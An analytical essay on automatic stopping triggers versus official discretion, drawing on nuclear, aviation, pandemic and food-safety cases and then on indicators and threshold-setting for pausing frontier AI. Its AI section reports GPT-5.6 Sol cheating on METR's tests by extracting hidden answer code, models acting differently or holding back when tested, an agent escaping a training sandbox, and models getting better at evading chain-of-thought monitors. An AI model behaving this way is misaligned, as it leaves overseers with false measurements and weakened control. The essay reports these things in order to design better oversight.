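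The matrix had been in use for less than a year when cracks turned up in the tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor in South Carolina. On 3 August 2001, the NRC asked the owners of similar plants to inspect their tubes by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. An inspection required shutting down the reactor. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop at the end of March. On 21 November, the NRC official in charge of reactor regulation sent the commissioners a draft order to shut the plant. Eight days later, he accepted a compromise under which Davis-Besse would take extra precautions and run until 16 February.

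Workers opened the reactor and found cracked tubes. Acid leaking from them had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple in the six-inch steel lid. In that spot, only an inner lining less than a third of an inch thick still held the cooling water in. The lining was not designed to withstand the pressure, and it had begun to bulge. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) calls this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

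The NRC's inspector general concluded that the delay had been "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. He also found that the agency seemed to want absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant, although its legal standard was reasonable assurance of safety. He noted that the staff had picked 31 December because it was practical, giving plants about five months to prepare. The staff had no good answer when people asked why that date was safer than 1 January. Regulators who set a threshold for convenience can expect the same question when it comes time to enforce it.

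Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman, rejected nearly all of this on behalf of the commissioners. He wrote that the request had always allowed a plant to justify a later date, and that the relevant experts had unanimously agreed that running until February posed no significant safety concern. He added that the cracks had turned out to be of the size and type the staff predicted, and that it was unfair to judge the NRC's decision-makers by corrosion none of them knew about. Long, one of the reviewers, disputed the agency's description of his position. In *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision*, he told the commissioners that he was one of three staff members who had voted to issue the order.

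Meserve was right about hindsight, because corrosion the staff did not know about is not evidence that they judged the cracks badly. But GAO's main criticisms concern what the NRC knew and did in November 2001. The agency had no guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant, so it borrowed guidance meant for changes to operating licences. It initially decided that the plant failed several of the safety factors in that guidance, and never made clear whether or how the plant came to meet them. It took more than a year to give its reasons. Its estimate of the accident risk was above the level it normally accepted, and GAO's consultants thought the estimate was too low. The NRC (2004) objected that a draft of GAO's report lacked balance, and declined to write guidance for shutdown decisions.

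If the deadline had allowed no delay, the plant would have shut 47 days earlier and the hole would have been found sooner. That would have been partly luck, because the NRC had set the deadline to find cracked tubes, not a corroded lid. The action matrix did not help either, because the NRC consistently rated the plant's operator a good performer during the years when the lid was probably corroding. The NRC's own inspectors had seen acid deposits on the lid but did not realise what they could mean, so nothing bad went into the ratings.

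### The 737 MAX between two crashes

A new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused flight software to push the nose down repeatedly. On 7 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots on handling the fault, though it could have grounded the model while Boeing worked on new software.

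In December, the FAA's analysts estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected the software. A committee of the House of Representatives made the estimate public a year later. The aircraft kept flying, and on 10 March 2019 a second one crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day and the European Union the day after that. On 12 March the FAA still said it had no basis for grounding it. It did so on 13 March, citing new evidence that linked the two crashes.

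Fifteen crashes over several decades is one every few years. An official who had that figure and expected new software within months might reasonably have thought there was time. The weak point was Boeing and the FAA's assumption that crews would recognise the fault and respond quickly, which the crew in the first crash had not managed to do.

The FAA and the NRC each estimated that a risk was serious, expected a remedy soon, and let operation continue until then with extra precautions. The reactor ran without an accident until its inspection, but a MAX crashed before its remedy was ready. If a rule had required the FAA to ground any aircraft whose estimated risk exceeded a set level, a strict enough level would have grounded the MAX in December. Such a rule would also have given people a reason to fight over the estimate, because both the analysts and Boeing would have known that a high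 number would ground the fleet.

### Germany's emergency brake

Germany went from an agreed trigger to an automatic one within two months, during the third wave of covid-19. On 3 March 2021, the federal government and the 16 states agreed on an "emergency brake". An area would return to stricter rules if its seven-day total of new infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 residents for three days running. Each state had to put this into its own regulations, and several softened it. Brandenburg at first used a threshold of 200. Others let shops and services stay open to customers with a negative test.

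Parliament then put the brake into federal law, effective 23 April. A district that had been above 100 for three days came under a night curfew and limits on private meetings two days later, whatever its state government preferred. Above 165, schools had to stop teaching in person. The curfew and the other limits ended once the district had been below the threshold for five working days in a row. The law expired at the end of June, and the Constitutional Court later upheld its curfews and contact limits.

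The federal law made the rules more uniform, but it is much less clear that it reduced infections. Reported cases peaked within days of its start and then fell fast. That peak came too soon for the law to explain it, because infections take a week or more to show up in the figures. Statisticians at the University of Munich pointed out in May 2021 that the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, had already fallen below 1. Vaccination was also speeding up, the weather was getting warmer, and schools and employers were testing more people. A committee of experts that reviewed the country's pandemic measures in 2022 complained that poor data and overlapping measures made it hard to tell what effect any single measure had.

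Comparing districts under the brake with districts outside it does not solve the problem, because a district comes under the brake after an unusually bad run of days, and numbers often fall after such a run whatever anyone does. This makes almost any trigger hard to evaluate, including the stock market circuit breaker.

### Where rules did worse

The best evidence for discretion comes from an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018). For about two years, the researchers roughly doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen half of 960 industrial plants. They assigned the extra visits at random instead of letting the regulator choose where they went. The regulator continued to inspect the other half as it saw fit.

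Plants in the treatment group were inspected twice as often but complied with pollution limits only slightly more often. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's own visits did, and the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme cases. Officials evidently knew a lot about which plants were dirty. In a model of the regulator's behaviour that the researchers fitted to the results, half of all plants would get less than one discretionary inspection a year, while the plants the regulator expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution about three times as much as those assigned at random.

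The factor of three depends on the model as well as on the experiment. A bigger limitation here is that random assignment ignores everything known about a plant, whereas a suspension trigger responds to a measurement. The experiment shows that officials can have useful knowledge that a crude rule ignores, but it didn't test them against a good indicator. It was also about where to look for violations, and an official who is good at that may still hesitate to shut down a large employer.

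One trigger in American food law was too strict to survive. Under the Delaney clause of 1958, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may not approve a food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. The clause makes no allowance for the size of the dose or the risk, and it has no override.

In 1977 a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats fed very large amounts of saccharin, and the FDA proposed to ban it. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market. Diabetics and dieters protested, and in November Congress suspended the ban for 18 months and required a warning label instead. It repeatedly renewed the suspension. Later research indicated that the tumours came from a process in rats that does not occur in humans. In 2000 the government took saccharin off its list of likely carcinogens, and Congress dropped the label.

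The trigger had apparently given a false alarm, but Congress did not know that in 1977. It intervened because the ban was unpopular, and would probably have done so even if saccharin had been dangerous. When a rule has no override, the legislature can still override it, and may do so on worse grounds than a well-drafted override provision would allow.

The clause also became stricter over time, as the early circuit breaker did. Chemists learned to detect smaller traces, so more substances fell under a law that allowed no risk. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to exempt pesticide residues that posed negligible risk, but a federal court ruled in 1992 that it could not. Congress removed pesticides from the clause four years later.

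### How far the comparison goes

These cases are not a random sample, because inspectors general and congressional committees investigate when something has gone badly wrong. If officials had allowed the same delay at Davis-Besse and found a sound lid, there would have been no inquiry, and few people outside the industry would remember the decision. Regulators must make many such judgements that turn out well and that nobody writes a report about. Triggers also have unrecorded successes, such as a bank that raises capital early and never appears in the statistics.

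The disasters, which come from three industries, are therefore strong evidence that officials with a clear warning and the power to act sometimes wait too long, but they can't show how often this happens. The evidence on frequency is thinner, and nearly all of it comes from banking. GAO's 1991 sample of 72 banks was drawn from troubled banks rather than failed ones, and its figures for 2006 to 2010 cover every bank that crossed the capital threshold. The two periods can be compared only roughly, because the recession after 2007 was much deeper than the conditions in which Congress wrote the rule. All four federal regulators told GAO that nobody had designed the rule for a decline that steep.

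The cases also differ in how many people a stop would hurt, which may explain part of the apparent difference between triggers and judgement. Closing a failing bank moves its deposits to another bank, usually within days. Grounding an airliner disrupts hundreds of routes, and banning saccharin would have left diabetics without a sweetener. Separating the two effects would require randomly assigning a stopping rule to some regulators and leaving others to decide the same kind of case themselves. The Gujarat experiment came closest to this, but it dealt only with inspections.

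## Choosing what to measure

Capital was a poor basis for the American bank rule because it usually fell only after other problems had appeared. A trigger for AI can be based on the computing power used in training, performance in tests, estimated risk, incidents, the strength of safeguards, or how well people can monitor what a model does. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed another indicator, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

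Experts mostly want several indicators, each for its own purpose. For the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 166 of the 379 specialists invited from AI policy and research responded to 98 statements in the autumn of 2024. Participants generally agreed that one threshold might call for closer scrutiny of a model and another for a pause in its development. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce. They also worried that companies would underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. The researchers never directly asked whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds were.

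### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. Above that threshold, the AI Act classes a general-purpose model as a systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties.

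Training compute can be estimated earlier than almost any other indicator. A developer has to reserve chips before training starts, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use, and an auditor can check that figure against the chip supplier's records.

Training compute is only a loose guide to what a model can do. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take a tenth of that in a little over three years, and a model with that ability will fall below a threshold of 10²⁵. A developer can also stay under the threshold by training a small model on the answers of a larger one, or by giving a finished model more time to reason.

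The survey's participants disagreed about how much weight compute should carry. Some liked it because it is easy to measure and check, while others thought developers would game it and it would soon be out of date. Most agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a model is too dangerous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using compute as a first filter to pick out models that need a closer look.

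### Tested capability

Koessler and colleagues would base the decision itself mainly on tests of what a model can do. Test results are available later than compute figures because they require a model, although a developer can start with partly trained versions. Tests are also becoming harder to run well.

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, rates models by their time horizon, which is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. For example, training a simple classifier takes about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model takes about four hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks are that long. One more success among those five raises the success rate on them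 by 20 percentage points.

Cheating caused a bigger problem in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. It caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports how much the result depended on the scoring.

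| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Sol's time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

The top of that confidence interval is about five and a half years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement.

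If a rule had required work to stop once a model scored 40 hours, Sol would have stayed below the threshold under METR's usual scoring but crossed it under the other two methods. A rule that names a test therefore has to specify the scoring too. METR's usual scoring also lowers a model's score when it cheats on a task it could have solved honestly, which could give a developer close to the threshold less reason to train the model not to cheat.

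METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of existing models and did not reach the level that OpenAI calls Critical for AI self-improvement. That may well have been right, but it relied on expert judgement, which a trigger is supposed to replace. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was reporting that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

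Outsiders need the developer's help to run such tests properly. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol before release, including the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

A developer can get a low score without falsifying anything, by giving the model fewer attempts, worse tools or less time. The model can also distort the result, because models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report on a model from November 2026, which found more signs of this than in its predecessor. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, because a model that fails a dangerous task may have been tested badly or may have held back, while a model that completes it without cheating has shown that it can do it.

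### Estimated risk

Capability matters because of the harm it might lead to, so a rule could limit the harm directly, as some industries do. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues think a limit of this kind is the ideal basis for a decision in theory, but that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide anything alone.

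A simple estimate of weapons risk might multiply four numbers: how many people a year try to build a weapon, what share of them use the model, how much the model raises their chance of success, and how many people a success would kill. If each number could be three times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 81. Independent errors would partly cancel, but an error of a factor of nine would still be unsurprising. An analyst can make such an estimate before training begins. Outsiders can check the multiplication much more easily than the inputs, and a company that wants a low answer can choose favourable inputs.

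Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest using risk indirectly. Someone with the authority, ideally a regulator, first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and the rule uses those capabilities as its thresholds.

The calculation can produce a threshold that nobody can test. Suppose that 20 people a year would try to build a weapon, that half of them would use the model, and that society would accept one extra success in 1,000 years. The threshold would then be an increase of 0.01 percentage points in each user's chance of success. Even if none of these people could succeed without the model, and testers could safely stage real attempts with it, the testers would need about 30,000 failures in a row to be 95% sure that the chance of success was no higher than 0.01%. The calculation is still useful because people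 have to state their assumptions to do it, but the capability threshold will depend partly on judgement.

### Incidents

Counting incidents avoids most of the guesswork, since they have already happened. But it also delays the trigger, as happened with the World Bank's pandemic bonds.

In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds whose buyers would lose some or all of their money to poor countries in a serious outbreak. A coronavirus outbreak would trigger a payout only if it had lasted at least 12 weeks, had killed at least 250 people, including at least 20 in a second country, and was still growing. An outside firm used the World Health Organization's figures to determine whether an outbreak met these conditions, which left little room for dispute.

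The World Health Organization declared covid-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The outbreak met the bonds' conditions only at the end of March, and the firm did not confirm that until April. The confirmation released about $196 million, including money from related insurance contracts, after the virus had reached most of the world. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people without triggering the bonds, because too few people died in any second country.

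Each condition protected investors from paying for an outbreak that soon died out. But since all of the conditions had to hold at once, there could be no payout until the last one was met. The indicator also depended on reported deaths, and a country with few tests will miss some.

A rule for AI could trigger a suspension sooner if it counted near misses as well as harm. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an enclosed computer system meant to keep it off the open internet. The company said the pause had "a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

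If near misses automatically stopped work, companies would have a reason not to look for them. Outsiders can often confirm an attack on another company's computers, but they may never hear about a model's escape that caused no damage. A company that monitors its models closely would also report more incidents than a careless one. Incident counts rise with use, too. If twice as many people use a model and incidents double, each use is as dangerous as before, but the total harm has doubled. The rule therefore has to specify whether it limits the danger per use or the total harm.

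### Safeguards and monitoring

The second thing to measure, in rules that demand safeguards, is how strong those safeguards are. Developers typically pay people to attack their defences. The attackers look for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give help it is supposed to refuse) or try to break into the systems that store the model's weights. They can do this only once the defences exist, which may be shortly before release. A newly published jailbreak can also make the results out of date overnight. In the safety report that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI said that its new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks in some respects and that it had adjusted what they refuse.

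The easiest way to get a good result is to hire weak attackers or give them little time. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the attackers itself and paying them for each success.

Monitorability is how well monitors can catch a system misbehaving. The monitor is often another AI model, which reads the system's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. Testers can tell a model to carry out a forbidden task in secret and count how often the monitor catches it. Unlike most of the other indicators, monitorability signals danger when it falls. It measures whether people would find out about a danger, so it could be useful even for dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

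Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. OpenAI's report found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

An outside tester needs the raw chain of thought, which the developer has to provide. Training could also teach a model to write innocent-looking reasoning without changing what it does. After testing Sol, METR took some comfort from how obvious the cheating was, but warned that a model showing much less bad behaviour might have learned to hide it. Under a rule based on the amount of misbehaviour caught, that model would count as an improvement. Planting misbehaviour and measuring the share that monitors catch is better, although a model that recognises the exercise could distort that measure too.

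### Perplexity

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI developers use perplexity to compare their models and to set shared limits. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. To calculate it, take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, average the negative logarithms, and raise *e* to that average. For a text of two tokens:

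- Model A gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Its log-perplexity is (ln 2 + ln 8) ÷ 2 = 1.39, and its perplexity is 4.
- Model B gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2. Its log-perplexity is (ln 2 + ln 2) ÷ 2 = 0.69, and its perplexity is 2.

A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would apply when perplexity fell below a set value.

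Developers can calculate perplexity throughout pretraining, long before the model is finished. Pachocki argues for using it because new abilities have appeared as it fell. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's log-perplexity figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI saw major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity below 0.8. Pachocki expects more between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be, and he conceded that nobody could easily have predicted the earlier ones either. A fall in perplexity might therefore indicate that new abilities are coming without showing whether they are dangerous.

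He also listed weaknesses, quoted in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Laboratories train on different mixtures of data and calculate perplexity on different texts, so their numbers are hard to compare. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which other companies do not have. Microsoft's head of AI made the same objection about comparing scores, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

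Even on the same text, a model's perplexity per token depends on how the company divides words into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total negative log-probability of 100. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 140, their log-perplexities per token are 1.0 and 0.71. A limit at 0.75 would stop the second company but not the first. Dividing by the number of characters instead would give both the same score, and OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment was easy. The companies would still have to agree on a text.

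The most serious weakness of perplexity is that it doesn't capture gains in capability after pretraining. Writing out a chain of thought makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledged. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Models improved greatly in that time, mostly through later stages of training, but a trigger based only on perplexity would hardly have registered the change. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph could be partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little test data. Mowshowitz doubts this explanation.

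*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the less accurate of two models can have the lower perplexity. A model that is usually right but very overconfident when wrong can have higher perplexity than a less confident model that makes more mistakes.

In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could game the measure by raising its model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cared about. Davidmanheim replied that most other measures would be easier to game, but agreed that a company could deliberately spoil its score on a particular text. A company close to a limit would have a strong incentive to do that, so an independent body should hold the text and keep it secret.

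OpenAI returned to the idea a week later in *People must remain in control of the future*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed using perplexity alongside other evaluations, with a first threshold that depends on whether people can still monitor the models. This solves part of the problem, because monitoring tests can use the finished model. But as Constantin points out, the statement does not specify the first threshold, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. So far OpenAI has proposed only an indicator and the outline of a restart condition.

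### Four tests for an indicator

An indicator should change early, be hard to game, be easy to verify, and mean the same thing at every firm. None of the candidates meets all four criteria.

| Indicator | Early? | Hard to game? | Cheap to verify? | Comparable across firms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tested capability | Fairly | Partly | No | If one body runs the same test |
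| Estimated risk | Yes, but unreliably | No | No | Only with shared assumptions |
| Incidents | Only near misses | No | Only public harm | Only with shared definitions |
| Safeguards | Often just before release | If outsiders choose the attackers | No | If the same attackers try each firm |
| Monitorability | Fairly | Not yet clear | No | If one body runs the same test |
| Perplexity | Yes | Partly | Yes, with access to the model | Only on the same text, per character |

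An indicator passes the first test only if people can read it and act on it while a stop would still help. The pandemic bonds would have failed this test, because their wait of at least 12 weeks is too long for a disease that spreads around the world in less. To test for gaming, the designer can ask someone to find the easiest way to improve the reading without making the technology safer. Testing verification requires a trial run in which an outsider repeats the measurement using only the access that the rule guarantees. Testing comparability requires the same trial at two firms.

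The designer should also check that the indicator tracks the danger, by calculating it for older models whose abilities are now well known. Perplexity would track the danger poorly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as would compute wherever a small new model is as capable as a large old one.

Since each indicator misses something, a rule will probably need more than one. The rule could use compute to determine which models need testing, and require work to stop if tests showed either a dangerous capability or a serious loss of monitorability. Requiring both would repeat the fault of the pandemic bonds, because work would continue until the slower of the two appeared.

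The rule also has to cover cases where nobody can get a reliable measurement, as happened with Sol. As with safeguards, work should have to wait, in this case until a test shows that the model is below the threshold. This gives the developer a reason to help make the test work.

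## Setting the threshold

Even a good indicator gives some safe models worse readings than some dangerous ones, so any threshold will lead to some mistakes. Lowering the threshold causes more false alarms, and raising it causes more misses. To set it, the designer has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss.

### What each mistake costs

Let F be the cost of a false alarm: what society loses by stopping a safe model instead of letting it run. Let M be the cost of a miss: what society loses by letting a dangerous model run instead of stopping it. If the model has a probability p of being dangerous, letting it run has an expected cost of pM, and stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Stopping is better when

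pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F/(F + M).

If F is 2 and M is 98, the threshold is 2%, so the rule can stop a model that is almost certainly safe. This is the break-even point because, among 50 models that each have a 2% chance of being dangerous, one is dangerous on average. Stopping all 50 causes an expected loss of 49 × 2 = 98 from the safe models, and letting them all run causes an expected loss of 1 × 98 = 98 from the dangerous one.

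Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Just as B includes only the harm that treatment can prevent, M includes only the harm that a stop would prevent. If rivals would cause half the harm anyway, M falls from 98 to 49 and the threshold rises to 3.9%. If they would cause 90% of it, the threshold rises to 17%.

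Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same probability twice. Suppose a model with a dangerous capability has a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe with a loss of 980. If p is the probability that the model has the capability, M is 98, which already includes the one in ten. If p is the probability of the catastrophe, M is 980. Using the probability of the catastrophe with an M of 98 would make the risk look a tenth of its real size.

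### From a probability to a test score

Tests produce scores, so the designer has to work out which score corresponds to a 2% chance of danger. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, and that safe models score around 40 and dangerous ones around 60. Suppose also that the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10.

Before the test, the odds that a model is dangerous are 1 to 9. A score of x multiplies those odds by how much more often dangerous models get that score than safe ones do, which for these two curves is e^((x − 50)/5). The best cut-off is the score at which the odds reach 2 to 98:

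(1/9) × e^((x − 50)/5) = 2/98, so x = 50 + 5 ln(18/98) ≈ 41.5.

The table compares this rough test with a more precise one that has half the standard deviation.

| | Rough test (standard deviation 10) | Precise test (standard deviation 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Best cut-off | 41.5 | 47.9 |
| Safe models stopped | 44% | 6% |
| Dangerous models missed | 3% | 0.8% |
| Average cost per model | 1.11 | 0.18 |

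Better measurement mainly reduces needless stops. Out of 1,000 models, the precise test stops about 52 safe ones instead of 395, and misses about one dangerous model instead of three. A developer that finds the rule too strict therefore has a good reason to pay for better tests.

With the rough test, the cut-off is still the best one available even though four out of five stops are false alarms. Moving it to 50, halfway between the two groups, would lead the test to make each kind of mistake 16% of the time. The average loss would then be 1.84 per model, which is more than the 1.80 from stopping every model without testing.

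These figures assume that dangerous models don't hold back during tests. If 5% of them scored like safe models, the rough test would miss 6% of dangerous models instead of 3%, and the precise test would miss 5% instead of 0.8%. The precise test would still prevent many false alarms, but it would lose most of its advantage in catching dangerous models.

### Allowing for delay

A model can become more dangerous between the measurement and the stop. If an indicator doubles every four months and work stops six weeks after the measurement, the indicator grows by about 27% in that time. The threshold therefore has to be 1/1.27, or about 79%, of the dangerous level.

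The interval between tests adds to the delay. If a model is just under the threshold on the day of a test, nobody will find out that it has crossed until the next one. The formula for the worst case is

threshold = dangerous level × 2^(−(delay + interval)/doubling time).

| Time between tests | Time from measurement to stop | Threshold, as a share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|
| None (continuous testing) | Six weeks | 79% |
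| Three months | Six weeks | 47% |
| One month | Six weeks | 66% |
| One month | One week | 81% |

This calculation gives a size for the buffer that Karnofsky proposed for if-then commitments. With a wide buffer, work will often stop earlier than it needs to. With a threshold of 47%, work could stop anywhere between 59% and 100% of the dangerous level, depending on when the next test falls. A developer that tests monthly and can stop within a week may safely set a much higher threshold.

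The doubling time is an estimate. If the indicator doubled every three months instead of four, a model just under the 47% threshold could reach 129% of the dangerous level before work stopped. Growth may also be uneven, since a larger model can score far above the previous one. Testing at set points during training, as well as on set dates, would catch some of these jumps.

### More than one threshold

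With a single threshold, the only choices are to stop or do nothing. A doctor who is unsure can also order another test, so *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat at once above the upper one, and test further in between.

The same method works for AI. Suppose that a detailed expert review costs 0.5, including the time it takes, and gives the wrong answer for one in ten safe models and one in ten dangerous ones. Its expected cost is

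0.5 + (0.1 × 98p) + (0.1 × 2(1 − p)) = 0.7 + 9.6p.

Review has the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.8% and 11%. Below that range, it is better to let the model run (expected loss 98p), and above it, to stop immediately (expected loss 2 − 2p). On the rough test, 0.8% and 11% correspond to scores of about 37 and 51, so a model scoring below 37 would continue, one scoring above 51 would stop, and one in between would go to review.

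The rule would now stop 19% of safe models instead of 44% and miss slightly fewer dangerous ones, but reviewers would have to examine about 45% of all models. The calculation assumes that a model does no harm during the review and that the reviewers don't repeat the test's mistakes. If they rely on the same flawed questions, the review adds little.

Safety regulators also use graded thresholds. Koessler and colleagues describe how the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. In many industries, companies must reduce a risk between two such levels until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means until further measures would cost grossly more than they were worth. Critics find that phrase vague, and the middle grade of an AI rule will be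 just as vague unless the rule specifies what the developer must do at that grade and which work must stop in the meantime.

### Testing more than once

A cut-off that suits a single test will stop many more safe models if developers repeat the test. On the precise test, a safe model has a 6% chance of scoring above 47.9 each time. If the test's errors are independent from month to month, the model has about a 51% chance of doing so at least once in a year of monthly tests.

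Researchers who run clinical trials have the same problem. They check the results several times so that they can stop early if a treatment clearly works or does harm. Suppose they stop as soon as they see a difference that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. If they check five times, a treatment with no effect has about a 14% chance of appearing to have one.

Statisticians deal with this by setting a stopping boundary, which applies a stricter standard at each look to keep the overall chance of a false finding at 5%. For five looks, Pocock's boundary requires a result that chance would produce less than about 1.6% of the time at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary starts at about 0.0005% and relaxes to about 4% by the last look, so only overwhelming evidence can end a trial near the beginning.

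Copying these boundaries into a rule for AI would be a mistake. They limit false alarms, and the O'Brien–Fleming boundary does so by making it very hard to stop early. When a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, stopping early matters more. For much the same reason, trials often use a looser boundary for signs of harm than for signs of benefit.

Developers could instead average the results. The average of four rough tests with independent errors has a standard deviation of 5, so it's as good as one precise test. But a flaw that all four tests share doesn't average out, and if the model is improving, the average lags behind its current ability.

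Repeated testing can also help a dangerous model pass. Such a model has a 3% chance of passing one rough test, but that chance rises to 28% if the developer runs the test ten times and reports only the best result. The rule should therefore fix the number of tests in advance and count them all.

Using several indicators has a similar effect. If a rule has five triggers, each with an independent 6% chance of stopping a safe model, at least one will fire for 27% of safe models. Misses also add up, so if society will accept a certain total risk, the limit for each danger has to be lower than that total. American regulators of rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million.

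### The Sahm rule

A designer can also back-test a threshold by applying it to past cases to see how it would have performed. Economists have done this at length with a simple trigger for recessions. Sahm's *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* (2019) proposed that the American government automatically send people money at the start of a recession. The trigger fires when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises at least 0.50 percentage points above its low in the previous 12 months.

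Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, found the half-point threshold by trial and error. According to the blog The Dangerous Economist (2020), she spent weekends testing different increases over different periods in a huge spreadsheet. She used a three-month average because random monthly changes could cause false alarms. She measured the rise from a recent low because the normal rate of unemployment changes over the decades, so a trigger set at a fixed rate would have become stricter or looser over time.

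On past data, the rule would have fired in each of the six recessions between 1970 and 2018, on average within three months of the start, and never outside a recession or its aftermath. Since 1980, the committee that officially dates American recessions has taken an average of 6.3 months to announce that one has begun (Michaillat, 2025, *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*). Sahm found one earlier false alarm, in 1959, six months before a recession began.

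Sahm aimed to avoid false alarms, which amounts to a judgement about how costly they are compared with failing to act in a recession. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, calculated that when unemployment was between 0.20 and 0.29 points above its low, the economy was already in recession about 11% of the time. By the cost formula, waiting at that point makes sense only if failing to act in a recession is less than about eight times as costly as a needless payment.

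The Sahm rule was triggered on 2 August 2024, when the government reported that unemployment had reached 4.3% in July. Sahm immediately said she didn't think the country was in a recession, according to Marketplace's *How reliable is the Sahm rule as a recession indicator?* (2024). Unemployment had risen partly because more people were looking for work, as immigration recovered and people who had left the workforce during the pandemic returned. In 2019 she had said such changes might distort the signal, but had judged it remarkably reliable at the start of recessions.

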